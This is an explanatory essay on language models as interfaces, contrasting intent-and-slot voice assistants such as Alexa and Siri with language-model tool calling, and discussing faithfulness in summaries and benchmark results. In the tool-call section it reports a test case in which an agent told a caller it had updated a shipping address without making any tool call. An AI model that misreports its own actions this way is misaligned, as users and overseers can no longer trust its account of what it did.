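# Language models as human-machine interfaces: phrasing, summarisation and translation

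## What it means to call a language model an interface

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write replies to what people type. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind. People use them to look up facts, as they would in an encyclopaedia, and to carry out tasks they describe or work on documents they supply. Several writers on technology hold that the models matter mainly for the second use, because they let people deal with machines and texts in ordinary language. In their view, this would be worth having even if nobody could trust the models on facts.

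A recent European law shows how much the two uses differ. In 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and postponed several deadlines. If somebody asks a model when the EU passed the amending law and supplies nothing else, the model can answer only from traces that the event left in its training text. A model whose training ended before that summer has no such traces, and a newer one could confuse several dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026). The law itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May.

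If the same person pastes in the law and asks for a one-page summary in Polish, the model can copy the correct date from the title. A reader who doubts the summary can compare it with the official Polish version of the law.

### Two gulfs, three paradigms

An interface is the means by which a person tells a machine what they want and sees what it did. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, the cognitive scientist Don Norman (2013) writes that people face a "Gulf of Execution" when they try to work out how a device operates, and a "Gulf of Evaluation" when they try to work out what happened. His example is a landlady's old filing cabinet. The handle and catch showed her what to do, so the gulf of execution was small until the drawer jammed. After that, nothing on the cabinet suggested what else to try, and when Norman twisted and pulled at it, he couldn't tell whether he was any closer to opening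 it. He divides an action into seven stages: forming a goal; planning, specifying and performing an action; then perceiving the result, interpreting it and comparing it with the goal. Clear controls help people plan, specify and perform the action, and feedback helps with the last three stages.

The drawer's failure was at least obvious. The Bactra Review of *The Psychology of Everyday Things*, the earlier edition of Norman's book, describes a worse case, in which the owner of a video recorder wants to record channel 4 at 8 pm on Thursday and gets no warning that the machine will record channel 5 at 9 pm the next Wednesday. Language models tend to fail without warning too. A summary with a wrong date reads as smoothly as one with the right date.

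The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen argues in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (2023) that the way people tell computers what they want has changed only twice. In batch processing, which began around 1945, a user handed in a complete set of instructions, often as a deck of punched cards, and collected a printout later, often the next morning. One mistake could ruin the whole run. From around 1964, computers that several people could share brought command-based interaction, in which user and machine take turns and the user can adjust after each step. Typed commands work this way, and so do windows and icons. This mainly made it easier for users to evaluate what the machine had done, though not always. The Unix operating system traditionally printed nothing when a command succeeded, which left people guessing about the state of the machine.

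Nielsen calls the newest interface paradigm "intent-based outcome specification", in which the user states the result and leaves the steps to the machine. He asked an image generator for the cover of a pulp science-fiction magazine, with a cowboy in a space suit on an airless planet. It produced four candidates in seconds, whereas he would have needed hundreds of commands in the Photoshop of 2021. But he did not like the space suits, and he found the tools poor at gradual correction. He points out that people have a harder time correcting the machine's output when they do not know how it was made. He also doubted that most people write well enough to get good results from a chat box, a difficulty called the articulation barrier.

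Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) reach a similar view in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, using Norman's terms. They argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution because users need only an intention and no longer have to specify actions. The gulf of evaluation may widen, since the output is probabilistic and somebody has to check it. Users also have to work out what they want in enough detail. Someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor", without saying that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring and plays golf, will get a generic toast.

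### What a language model does with a request

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and treats the probability of a passage as a product of probabilities for each token given the ones before it. For a three-token passage:

P(w₁, w₂, w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

In training, developers show the model enormous amounts of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. To generate text, the software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same request can produce different replies.

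After this training alone, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests and good responses, which is called instruction tuning. The most likely continuation of a request is then an attempt to carry it out. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in a Stanford survey, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, that such training also helps models make sense of vague or incomplete requests. Instruction tuning is therefore as much a part of the interface as the text box.

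The conversation is partly an illusion. Yates (2026) explains in *The universal translator* that with every new message, the software feeds the entire transcript back into the model, and the reply continues that transcript. The context window limits how much text the model can take in at once. A pasted law, the question about it and the earlier turns all count towards that limit.

The material for an answer can come from the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training, or from the context, which the user or other software supplies for each use. A closed-book answer draws only on the parameters. In a source-given task, such as summarising or translating a document, the material is in the context. In retrieval, which lies in between, software fetches documents, usually through a search, and places them in the context for the model to answer from. Even a source-given task relies partly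 on the parameters. When a model writes a Polish summary of a pasted law, the dates come from the context, but its ability to write Polish and to summarise comes from the parameters.

### Faithful and factual

When a task supplies a source text, the output can be right in two ways. It is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and factual if it is true of the world, whatever the source contains. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) observe in *FaithBench* that the word "hallucination" covers failures of both. If a passage contains the claim that water has a smell, a summary with the sentence "water is odorless" is factual but unfaithful.

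The AI Act is an example with more at stake. Its original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), says that the regulation applies from 2 August 2026, with some listed exceptions. Those exceptions did not include the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as software for screening job applicants. The amendment then moved the rules for these uses to 2 December 2027. A personnel manager might find the 2024 text, paste it into a chatbot in late 2026 and ask for a summary.

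- "The rules for recruitment software apply from 2 August 2026" is faithful to the text she supplied, and false.
- "The rules for recruitment software apply from 2 December 2027" is true, but nothing in the supplied text supports it.

She would probably prefer the true sentence. A historian of the legislation or a lawyer comparing versions would want the faithful one. A system could give the old date and note that the law has since changed, but it would need either retrieval or recent training. If the system silently corrects the date, the user cannot tell the correction from an invention. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of both. An early GPT model, summarising a news article on the race for London mayor, correctly added that the election was in 2016, though the article did not give the year. In the same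 sentence, it changed the candidate Zac Goldsmith's name to "Zac Goldwin".

Maynez and colleagues nonetheless accept additions that are true and improve the summary, though they acknowledge that researchers have reached no consensus on this. Early evidence is mixed on how often such additions are true. In the systems Maynez and colleagues tested, more than 90 per cent of the additions from outside the source were wrong, whereas Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found much of the unsupported content to be factual. Both studies tested systems older than ChatGPT, but the distinction between truth and faithfulness still matters, because a model with better general knowledge can make more true additions without becoming any more faithful to the source.

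### The calculator for words

The best-known statement of the interface view is a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"* (2023). Willison considers using a chatbot as a search engine a pervasive mistake, though he grants that it works fine for many questions. A model file has a finite size (he cites one of 3.9 gigabytes) and cannot hold every fact in its training text, yet the model produces a convincing answer to anything. He advises treating the model as a tool for manipulating language and pasting in the facts it should work with.

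He lists the tasks that fit: summarising an essay, answering a question from given paragraphs, pulling the facts out of an article as bullet points, rewording, suggesting titles, finding a word the user can only describe, and various kinds of play. In most of these, the user supplies the source text. But one of his playful prompts asks how Alexander Hamilton would rebut an argument, and for that a model needs a good deal of information about Hamilton that the user has not pasted in. So even in the essay that did most to popularise the interface view, some of the appeal comes from what the model learned in training.

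Willison warns that language models can make errors even when they are given the facts. He had caught both Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard inserting made-up details into text that should have come entirely from their search results. He also says the tools are far harder to use than they look, and he accepts a reader's point, from Andy Baio, that a language model, unlike a calculator, does not give the same answer every time.

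In his reply, *Word calculators don't add up*, Anthony Bucci raises a more basic objection than repeatability. As quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2023), he describes a calculator as having well-defined uses, a well-defined interface and well-understood behaviour in response to each key, whereas chatbots have none of these and come with "an open-ended set of unspecified use cases". Subramonyam and colleagues also use the calculator as their example of a conventional interface, with its functions fixed in advance, and place ChatGPT far from it.

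Bucci is right about the metaphor. A calculator is easy to trust because its limits are clear, so people know what to ask it and don't need to check the sum. A language model lacks those limits, so its users have to find out what it can do and check its output. Willison's advice to paste in the source still holds, because it gives the user something to check the answer against, even if the model works on the source less dependably than a calculator works on digits. *Is the 'Calculator for Words' analogy useful for communicating about LLMs? (2024)*, a preprint that weighs the two positions, reaches the compatible conclusion that the analogy is good at steering people away from search-engine habits but poor at teaching them what to do instead.

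In *Unbundling AI* (2023), the technology analyst Benedict Evans sees language models' lack of defined uses as their attraction. He argues that graphical interfaces opened computing to people who would never learn typed commands, but somebody still has to make every button. With a language model, "one piece of software could become any tool". Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa accepted open-ended input but had only a small stock of answers that staff had built by hand; language models could generate the answers too.

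Evans still has reservations about chat. When ChatGPT wrote his biography, it named the right kind of university but the wrong one, and he concluded, "This is not a database". He also argued that an empty text box doesn't show people what to ask for, and that memorising prompts that work is similar to memorising the typed commands that buttons replaced. He expected many tasks to end up in dedicated products that have buttons and run on a language model.

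### Models as knowledge bases

Four years before Willison's post, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) had pursued nearly the opposite idea. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, they tested whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base without further training. A knowledge base is a database of facts in a fixed form, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and building one takes a lot of labour. They turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing a fact if it ranked the right word high among some 21,000 candidates. Their best model was BERT, a Google system that learns by filling gaps in text. On general questions, BERT had the right answer among its ten best guesses 57.1 per cent of the time, against 63.5 per cent for a knowledge base that a system trained for the purpose had extracted from text. BERT did very badly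 on some relations, particularly those where one subject has several correct answers.

The figures are now mostly of historical interest, since a right answer anywhere in the top ten is a generous standard and BERT, with 340 million parameters, was tiny next to current models. Two features of the work still bear on the interface view. First, the advantages that Petroni and colleagues claim over ordinary knowledge bases include freedom from a designed schema and the ability to ask about any sort of relation, so a good part of their case for the model as a store of facts is that it is easy to query. Second, wording affects how many facts come out. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) searched automatically for better phrasings of the same questions and raised accuracy on the same benchmark from 31.1 to 39.6 per cent without changing the model's parameters.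 Any measurement of what is in a model therefore depends partly on how the questions are worded.

### Two claims and four tests

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The weak claim is that language models are a real advance as interfaces even where their facts are unreliable, though they may also be valuable stores of fact. To refute this claim, a critic would have to show that the models handle ordinary requests no better than earlier software did, or that they mishandle the material users give them so often that nobody saves any effort.

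The strong claim is that language models are valuable mainly as interfaces. Genestoux (2025), in *LLMs as User Interfaces*, calls them "a new kind of user interface, rather than a new kind of computer". He argues that they add no new capabilities and only make it faster to get a machine to carry out an idea. He gives the example of a drawing that would have taken him hours but took seconds with a prompt. Yates makes a more careful claim, that the model is a translator which turns an English description into code, or one language into another, and that the quality of the result depends on the quality of the description.

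Yates's own demonstration is a problem for the strong claim. He asked Claude for a modern Tetris clone, chose between two variants it offered, and had a working game in under five minutes. His request did not contain the rules of Tetris. Those came from the training data, in which, as he notes, the game should be well represented. If this is translation, the model supplied most of the content. The example doesn't affect the weak claim, but defending the strong one requires separating what the interface contributes from what the model's absorbed knowledge contributes, which is harder than its proponents allow.

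Four tests make both claims easier to check against evidence.

1. Does the system accept the user's own wording? A person should not need to learn a set phrase, or a trick of prompting, to get an ordinary thing done. This is the gulf of execution.
2. Does it do the task faithfully? For a summary or a translation the yardstick is the source. For an action, such as setting an alarm, it is whether the machine did what the user asked and nothing else.
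3. Can the user judge the result? Someone who asks for a Polish summary because she reads no English cannot compare it with the English law. The people who gain most from an interface of this sort may be the least able to catch its mistakes, and a system that does well on faithfulness can still fail them here.
4. Does all this hold across people and languages? Ziems and colleagues report that users consistently struggle to write prompts with enough detail, and that developers train the models mostly on data from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. An interface that works for a fluent writer of English has passed on the easiest case.

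## How Siri-era voice assistants worked and why ordinary phrasing defeated them

Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, Amazon released Alexa on its Echo loudspeaker in 2014, and Google Assistant followed in 2016. People could therefore talk to machines in ordinary language years before ChatGPT, but only a narrow range of requests worked. Each assistant had a fixed list of commands and could act on a sentence only if the software could match it to one of them. The three companies have since rebuilt their assistants around language models, as Alexa+, Gemini for Home and a new Siri.

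### From sound to action

*Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), a paper by Amazon engineers, describes in detail the older design behind Alexa's skills, the add-on programs that outside developers write, much like apps on a phone. Siri and Google Assistant differed in their details but followed the same broad plan. A request such as "Alexa, set an alarm for seven" went through eight steps.

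1. The wake word. The device monitors the sound in the room for one word, such as "Alexa". When it detects the word, it starts recording and sends the recording to the company's servers, which do the rest of the work. It can miss the word, or start recording because somebody on television said something similar.
2. Speech recognition. The recording goes in and text comes out: "set an alarm for seven". The recogniser weighs what the sounds could be against which sequences of words are likely. Noise, unfamiliar accents and unusual names lead it to the wrong text.
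3. Choice of domain. The text goes in and a subject area comes out, such as alarms, music, weather, general questions or one particular skill. An instruction can land among the questions, or a game among the songs.
4. Choice of intent. An intent is one command from the fixed list for that area, here something like SetAlarm. This step fails when the sentence resembles nothing on the list, or resembles the wrong item.
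5. Slot filling. Slots are the blanks that an intent needs, such as a time, a song or a room. The software puts "seven" into the time slot and converts it to a clock time. It may find no value, or one that it can read in two ways, as with seven in the morning and seven in the evening.
6. The dialogue manager. This part takes the intent and its slots and either passes on a finished command or asks a question. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a cab without naming a destination. Alexa asks where to, and on hearing "Portland" checks that the user means the one in Oregon. Requests that depend on an earlier exchange often fail here.
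7. The skill or built-in function. It receives the command in a structured form, carries it out, and returns text for the reply. An outside developer's service can be out of order.
8. The spoken reply. Speech software turns the text into sound, perhaps "Alarm set for 7 a.m." The reply is all that the owner of a loudspeaker without a screen has to go on, so a vague one leaves her guessing about which step went wrong.

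In the traditional design that Kumar and colleagues describe, the software picked out possible slot values before it chose the intent. Newer models did both at once.

Suppose someone says, "Alexa, make sure I'm up before the kids tomorrow." The wake word works, and the recogniser may well transcribe the sentence perfectly. But the sentence contains neither "alarm" nor "wake", so it matches no ordinary alarm intent. The software responds with an apology, offers a web search, or picks the nearest wrong command.

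Adding "make sure I'm up" to the list would not solve the problem. "Tomorrow" would fill a date slot, but "before the kids" is not a time, and the sentence doesn't give one elsewhere. Someone who lived in the house would know when the children usually wake up, but the dialogue manager could only ask for a time, so the speaker would have to work it out herself, which she had hoped to avoid.

### Building an intent

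To create an intent, a developer named it, declared its slots and wrote sample utterances, which are examples of what a user might say. An alarm intent in this style would look something like this:

```
Intent:   SetAlarm
Slots:    Time (a clock time), Date (a calendar date)
Samples:  set an alarm for {Time}
          wake me at {Time}
          wake me up {Date} at {Time}
```

Amazon's teaching example, a horoscope skill, had an intent called GetHoroscope, with slots for a star sign and a date. Its sample phrases ranged from full questions to just the name of a sign. *Examining user reviews of conversational systems* (2020) shows part of a real skill, a guessing game called High Low. Its developer listed four ways to make a guess: the number alone, or the number after "is it", "how about" or "could be". The list did not include other ordinary phrasings, such as "I'll go with forty".

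That player might still have succeeded, because Alexa could sometimes interpret phrasings missing from the samples. Kumar and colleagues describe two mechanisms that worked together. One compiled the samples into rules, which guaranteed that every listed phrasing would work. The other was a statistical model, trained on the same samples, that predicted the meaning of sentences the rules did not cover. To improve these predictions, Amazon shared data between skills, offered developers ready-made slot types for items such as dates, and gave the models information about which words belong to the same category.

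Kumar and colleagues thought a model that learned only from a developer's samples was unlikely to be very good. The skill did not exist yet, so the developer had no record of how customers talked to it and had to guess what they would say.

### Why skills needed their names

Users could make a built-in request, such as setting an alarm, by saying just the wake word first, but to use a skill they usually had to say its name as well. *SkillVet* (2021), an analysis of Alexa skills across 11 markets, gives the example of a skill called My Chef. The user says "Alexa, open My Chef" and then uses particular phrases to call up its functions.

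By November 2017 Alexa had more than 25,000 skills. Several might have suited the same request, such as one for a horoscope or a quiz, and Amazon did not want a badly made skill to intercept requests that Alexa could already handle, so it isolated each skill from the rest of the system. Customers had to enable a skill before using it, and while it was open they could not reach Alexa's own functions. Developers could choose almost any name, including one already in use, unless it was somebody else's protected brand. This arrangement let thousands of developers work without getting in each other's way, but Kumar and colleagues concede that it also made skills harder to reach and the interaction less natural. Amazon later began to suggest a skill when Alexa's built-in functions could not handle a request.

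*Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) shows the difficulties this caused users. The researchers gave each of five British households an Echo for a month, along with a separate recorder that kept the minute before the word "Alexa" and at least one minute after it. They collected over six hours of audio containing 883 requests. They illustrate their findings across the homes with excerpts from one family, whom they call the Kents.

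At a Mother's Day dinner, the Kents wanted a quiz. They could not remember the name of the Alexa skill, and the mother looked it up on her phone. When she later asked Alexa to "set us a family quiz", Alexa replied that it could not find the answer to her question. The daughter repeated the request almost word for word, and the son tried again with "please". Then the father said "enable family quiz", and Alexa offered them a skill called Neil Family Quiz.

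Porcheron and colleagues think "set" was probably not a command that would open the skill. Amazon's term for switching a skill on was "enable". The family had clearly said what they wanted three times, but they got it only when one of them used Amazon's term.

### Why nobody could list enough phrasings

Amazon could have accepted "set" as well, and a company with enough staff could keep adding words for years. This helps less than one might expect because people use so many different words for the same thing. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words that people spontaneously choose for objects in five areas where they might use a computer. Two people favoured the same word less than 20 per cent of the time. If a designer picks a single word for each thing, users who guess will fail 80 to 90 per cent of the time in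 many common situations.

*Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports that the chance of two people choosing the same word for a command is 7 to 18 per cent. To get rid of a file, people might try "remove", "delete", "erase", "kill", "destroy" or "trash". Accepting synonyms helps, but even with 20 of them for one command, the chance of a match was only about 80 per cent.

People also use the same word for different commands. In an application with 25 commands, two people who used the same word meant the same command only 15 per cent of the time. The Kents probably had this problem when they asked Alexa to "play" a game called Beat the Intro and it offered them a music station.

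Those figures are for single words, and the problem is worse for sentences. A slot saves some work, since one sample sentence with a blank for the time covers every time of day, but the wording around the blank still varies. If people have five ways of opening a request, six of naming the act, four of giving the time and three of giving the day, one alarm intent has 5 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 360 possible sentences. A statistical model can cover many of these because they share most of their words. But "Make sure I'm up before the kids" shares hardly any of those words, and there is no natural limit to the number of requests like it.

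Database researchers had met this problem long before Siri. From the 1970s onwards, they built interfaces that let people question a database in English instead of a formal query language. Brennan describes one group that listed 7,000 distinct ways to ask about programmers who work for department managers, using only common words and grammar. An interface that accepted thousands of these sentences would still reject some, and users could not tell which ones it allowed. Researchers call this the habitability problem.

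A menu shows users which options are available. Brennan notes that speech systems either offered a short list of choices, such as "yes" or "no" to a collect call, or relied on speakers to remember the acceptable terms. A list suits only tightly scripted exchanges, and remembering the terms suits experts but not casual users. Siri and Alexa mostly relied on users to remember the terms, though their friendly voices gave the impression that this wasn't necessary.

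Brennan's own experiments point to a partial remedy. Students questioned a small database through what they thought was a computer, but a person was supplying the answers. Sometimes the system replaced a student's word without comment, such as "college" with "school". At the next opportunity, students used the system's word 37 per cent of the time in typed sessions and 58 per cent in spoken ones. When the system asked outright whether "college" meant "school", the figures were 94 and 88 per cent. Brennan concluded that a system should use only words that it can also accept, because people will copy them.

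Alexa's replies gave the Kents no wording to copy. When it said it could not find an answer to a question, they could not tell from this that the useful word was "enable".

### What people did with the assistants

For *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users of voice assistants between November 2014 and February 2015. Ten used Siri, and the rest used Google Now or Microsoft's Cortana. Most started with colloquial questions, such as whether to take an umbrella, and then simplified until something worked. All 14 described economising on language by dropping words, keeping the keywords, slowing down or changing their accent. One had noticed that the word "weather" was enough, whatever other words she used.

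Users were therefore learning a command language without a manual. Half of those interviewed said they did not know what their assistant could do. Some felt lost among unknown possibilities, and others assumed it could do very little. When an important task failed, most gave up on it after two to six attempts and kept the assistant for simple jobs such as reminders. People without technical knowledge tended to blame themselves for the failures. They also started with higher expectations, which the programmed jokes seem to have raised further. One woman was surprised that Siri could tell a joke perfectly but not follow her requests.

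The study had fourteen participants, most of them British men, so it cannot provide reliable percentages. It may also understate users' frustration, because all the participants had used an assistant regularly for at least a month, which left out anyone who tried Siri for a week and gave up.

Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan and colleagues at Mozilla and Yahoo obtained the command histories of 170 households and individuals who used Alexa or Google Home. According to Mozilla, the histories held 259,164 commands from 2015 to 2017. Music, hands-free search and control of household devices were the most common uses on both systems. Device control, mostly of lights, made up about 17 per cent of Alexa commands and 10 per cent of Google Home commands.

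The pattern barely changed over the following years. Trippas, Gallagher and Mackenzie (2024), in *Re-evaluating the Command-and-Control Paradigm in Conversational Search Interactions*, collected 627,978 log entries from 173 Google Assistant users, covering 2021 to 2023. Of the 392,919 spoken commands, 26.5 per cent controlled household devices, 19.6 per cent asked the assistant to play something, and 17 per cent adjusted or stopped the sound. Alarms and the weather each made up 5 to 6 per cent. More than half of all sessions had a single interaction. Trippas and colleagues then filtered out the routine instructions, which left only about one spoken command in eight as a search for information.

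These figures partly reflect what people wanted from a loudspeaker, since requests for music and lights suit moments when their hands are full. But the logs were recorded after users had learned what not to try, so they are a poor guide to how much people would ask of an interface that took their own wording. One of Luger and Sellen's interviewees tried several times to book cinema tickets through Siri, failed, and stopped asking. His log from then on would have shown no sign that he wanted to book tickets by voice.

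### Mishearing and misunderstanding

Some requests failed because the speech recogniser produced the wrong text, and others failed although the text was right. The difference matters for the claim about language models, because interpreting sentences better does not by itself improve speech recognition.

When the Kents' daughter said "play Beat the Intro", Alexa asked whether she wanted a station for "b b intro". Alexa seems to have misheard her, in which case every later step could work as designed and still deliver the wrong thing. By contrast, when one of Luger and Sellen's interviewees asked Siri about the day's weather and then about tomorrow, Siri offered a web search for "what about tomorrow". It had recognised his words but failed to connect them to the previous question.

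Ammari's interviews contain a similar case. A man in his kitchen told the smart speaker there to "turn the light off", and nothing happened until he said "turn the kitchen light off". The recogniser had probably got the words right both times. A person in the kitchen would have known which light he meant, but the shorter command left the assistant's room slot empty.

The logs do not separate the two sorts of failure. Mozilla reports that in 17 per cent of the Google Home items and 11 per cent of the Alexa items, the device either had not understood or had mistaken overheard conversation for a command. The two companies recorded errors differently, so the gap does not show that Alexa was better. In the later Google logs, 7 per cent of all entries are marked as an unknown voice command. The share is about 10 per cent if one counts only unknown and recognised commands, leaving out notifications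 and other entries. Both figures omit cases where the assistant did the wrong thing without registering an error.

Accents make recognition worse, though none of these studies measured by how much. Misunderstood words or commands were the most common complaint among Luger and Sellen's interviewees. Four of the five women said their assistant could not reliably recognise their voices, while the men had less consistent trouble, but the sample is too small to establish a difference between the sexes. More than 95 per cent of the people who gave Trippas and colleagues their logs were native English speakers, so the error rate could well be higher for people with other accents.

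Users usually could not tell which kind of failure had occurred. Speaking more clearly helped if the recogniser had got the words wrong, and rewording helped if no intent had matched. The Kents did both, changing how they pronounced "Alexa" while swapping one verb for another. Sometimes they got no reply. Even successful requests usually took at least a second to answer, and after four or five seconds of silence the daughter concluded that "she" hadn't liked what they said.

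### What the old design did well

The intent-and-slot design was predictable and inexpensive to build and run. If the recogniser got the words right, a phrasing on the developer's list was certain to match, and it matched the same way from one day to the next. Amazon wanted developers to be able to test and correct a skill quickly, so it used models that trained in minutes. Its engineers also compressed the models so that they took little storage and could be loaded when a customer spoke.

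Whatever a customer said, the software could only issue a command that a developer had defined, with a value of a suitable type in each slot. A garbled request might start the wrong song, but it could not lead the assistant to invent a new way of tidying a calendar.

The fixed list of commands did not rule out harmful mistakes, because a listed command with the wrong value can do damage. Several of Luger and Sellen's interviewees refused to make calls by voice, and one worried about ringing a contact he had not spoken to for seven or eight years. All of them wanted to see a complex task on the screen before they trusted it. After repeated success with alarms, they accepted the spoken confirmation unless the alarm was important. About 85 per cent of the people in the later Google study said they were at least slightly satisfied with their assistant, which is plausible for a tool that mostly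 switched lights and played music.

Kumar and colleagues also expected the language software to go out of date quickly and designed for that. An intent with its slots works like a function call with its parameters, so a skill needed only the finished command, however the system had arrived at it. Amazon could therefore replace the part that matched sentences to commands without changing thousands of existing skills.

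## How language models turn free phrasing into actions

In the rebuilt assistants, a language model produces the finished command. It replaces the older components that picked an intent, filled its slots and chose what to ask the user. Those components used to fail on "make sure I'm up before the kids tomorrow".

### Writing a tool call

Developers who build on a language model do not list sentences. They describe, in ordinary words, each thing the software can do. The assistant places these descriptions in the model's context along with the user's request, the conversation so far and facts such as today's date. Descriptions for a household alarm might look like this, though developers usually write them in a stricter data format:

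```
set_alarm
  Sets an alarm in one room. If the user gives no time,
  look for one with list_alarms, or ask. Do not guess.
    time   date and time, such as 2026-12-07 06:30    required
    room   main bedroom, children's room or kitchen   required

list_alarms
  Returns the alarms for a date, with their rooms.
    date   such as 2026-12-07                         required
```

Suppose a mother says the sentence in her bedroom on Sunday 6 December 2026. It contains no clock time, so the model should first look for one:

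```
list_alarms(date = "2026-12-07")
```

This is a tool call, a structured command that the model writes as text. The model cannot run it. Other software does that and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. If the children's room has an alarm at 06:45, the next call can be:

```
set_alarm(time = "2026-12-07 06:15", room = "main bedroom")
```

The half-hour margin is a guess, so the spoken reply should include both times so that she can object. If the children have no alarm, the context doesn't show when they wake up, and the model should ask her. The risk is that it picks six o'clock without asking, and the clock accepts the call because it is well formed.

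As with intents and slots, the assistant can do only what a developer has provided for, and the software can reject a call that names a fourth room or gives "early" as a time. The difference is that nobody had to foresee the mother's sentence or write a rule connecting her alarm with the children's.

### Why unlisted wording works

A language model learns from a vast amount of text rather than from a developer's few samples. In novels, forum posts and notes to babysitters, people mention getting up early in many different ways. To predict the next word of such text well, the model has to learn that a parent who is "up before the kids" wakes earlier than they do, and that people use alarms for this. Instruction tuning then adds examples that pair requests and tool descriptions with the right response, which may be a tool call, a question, or a plain answer when no tool fits. What the model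 learns this way is general enough to work with tools that were not in its training data.

The best-known test of this skill is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which pairs requests with descriptions of functions, some from experts and some from users. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil et al., 2025) reports that the best models excel at single calls, while memory, decisions that depend on earlier results and long tasks remain open problems. The leaderboard has since moved towards those harder tasks. Web search and memory now make up 40 per cent of the total and conversations of several turns another 30, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page that tracks the scores. The best score on that page in October 2026 was 77.5, but because most of the total comes from harder tasks, it is a poor guide to how often a model can carry out a simple request such as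 setting an alarm.

Older language models were fussy in a different way from Alexa, because they could understand a request but still make mistakes because of its layout. *Quantifying Prompt-Format Sensitivity*, a summary of a 2023 paper by Sclar and colleagues, reports that changes in spacing, capital letters and separators moved the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 13B by up to 76 percentage points on classification tasks. That was a small model choosing labels from a few examples, so the figure may not hold for current assistants. Gorilla, the project behind the leaderboard, still considers format sensitivity worth checking and added a test for it in July 2025.

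Newer experiments show much smaller effects. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cut instructions from existing tests into short pieces and gave them to models as a bulleted list. On average, the 15 models performed 95 per cent as well with the list as with the original wording. The three weakest models performed only 86 to 92 per cent as well. On tool calls, GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the list, scoring 98.5 per cent against 94.7.

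People sometimes contradict themselves partway through a request, as in "four bags, or maybe two, no, leave it at four". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, put a proposed change and its rejection into the same message as the task. This lowered scores by an average of 7.5 percentage points across eight models and four kinds of task, even though the task was unchanged. Small models accounted for much of the drop. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna showed no drop on tool calls. For these models, the wording of a single complete request hardly seems to matter any more.

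### What the fixed list of commands guaranteed

Because a language model picks its tokens partly at random, the same request can lead to different tool calls, which could not happen with a listed phrasing. Engineers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and measured the gap between a model's good and bad runs on a scale of 0 to 100. When GPT-4o received the whole task in one message, the gap was 17.8 points at the default temperature and 2.8 at zero. Lowering the temperature can therefore restore most of the old consistency for simple requests, but when requests came in pieces, the gap was still around 30 points at zero.

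A set of tools limits what can go wrong, as the fixed list did, but the model writes both the call and the reply, and the two may not match. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a test of telephone agents, describes an agent that said "I've updated your shipping address" although it had made no tool call. The old Alexa could misunderstand an order, but a skill's code wrote its confirmations, so a developer could make sure that it said "alarm set" only after the alarm had been set. Developers can do the same with a language model by having ordinary software generate the confirmation from the result of the call, but they lose some of the free conversation they wanted.

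Using a language model also makes requests slower and more expensive. The model does a complete pass through its billions of parameters for every token it writes, and a request that needs a lookup, such as the one about the children, takes at least two rounds before the alarm is set. Laban and colleagues estimate that they spent about $5,000 on more than 200,000 simulated conversations, or about 2.5 cents each. That is cheap for a task that saves somebody ten minutes but expensive for turning on a lamp, especially for a company that has already sold the loudspeaker and charges nothing per request.

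### The same request in one message or in several

People often work out what they want while they are talking. A mother might ask for an alarm tomorrow, then add that it should be before the kids are up, then remember that Sam has swimming and gets up at six. Language models have done worst with requests that develop over a conversation like this, even though conversation seems the natural place to work them out.

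Laban and colleagues measured this by splitting instructions into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while some of them melt. The original gives all the facts at once. In the split version, a simulated user, played by another language model, first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies at most one more fact per message. The experiment used 600 instructions across six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and calling tools.

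Models performed 39 per cent worse on average when the task arrived in pieces. For tool calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 per cent to 36.3, and GPT-4.1 from 94.7 to 62.9. The wording cannot explain the drop, because the bulleted list contained the same pieces. Performance in good runs fell by only 16 per cent, so the models had not become much less able, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

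Laban and colleagues attribute the problem to models answering too early. A model often fills gaps in the first message with assumptions and produces a complete solution, and its later replies build on that solution even when new facts contradict it. Long answers make this worse because they contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models in the experiment, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did no better than the others.

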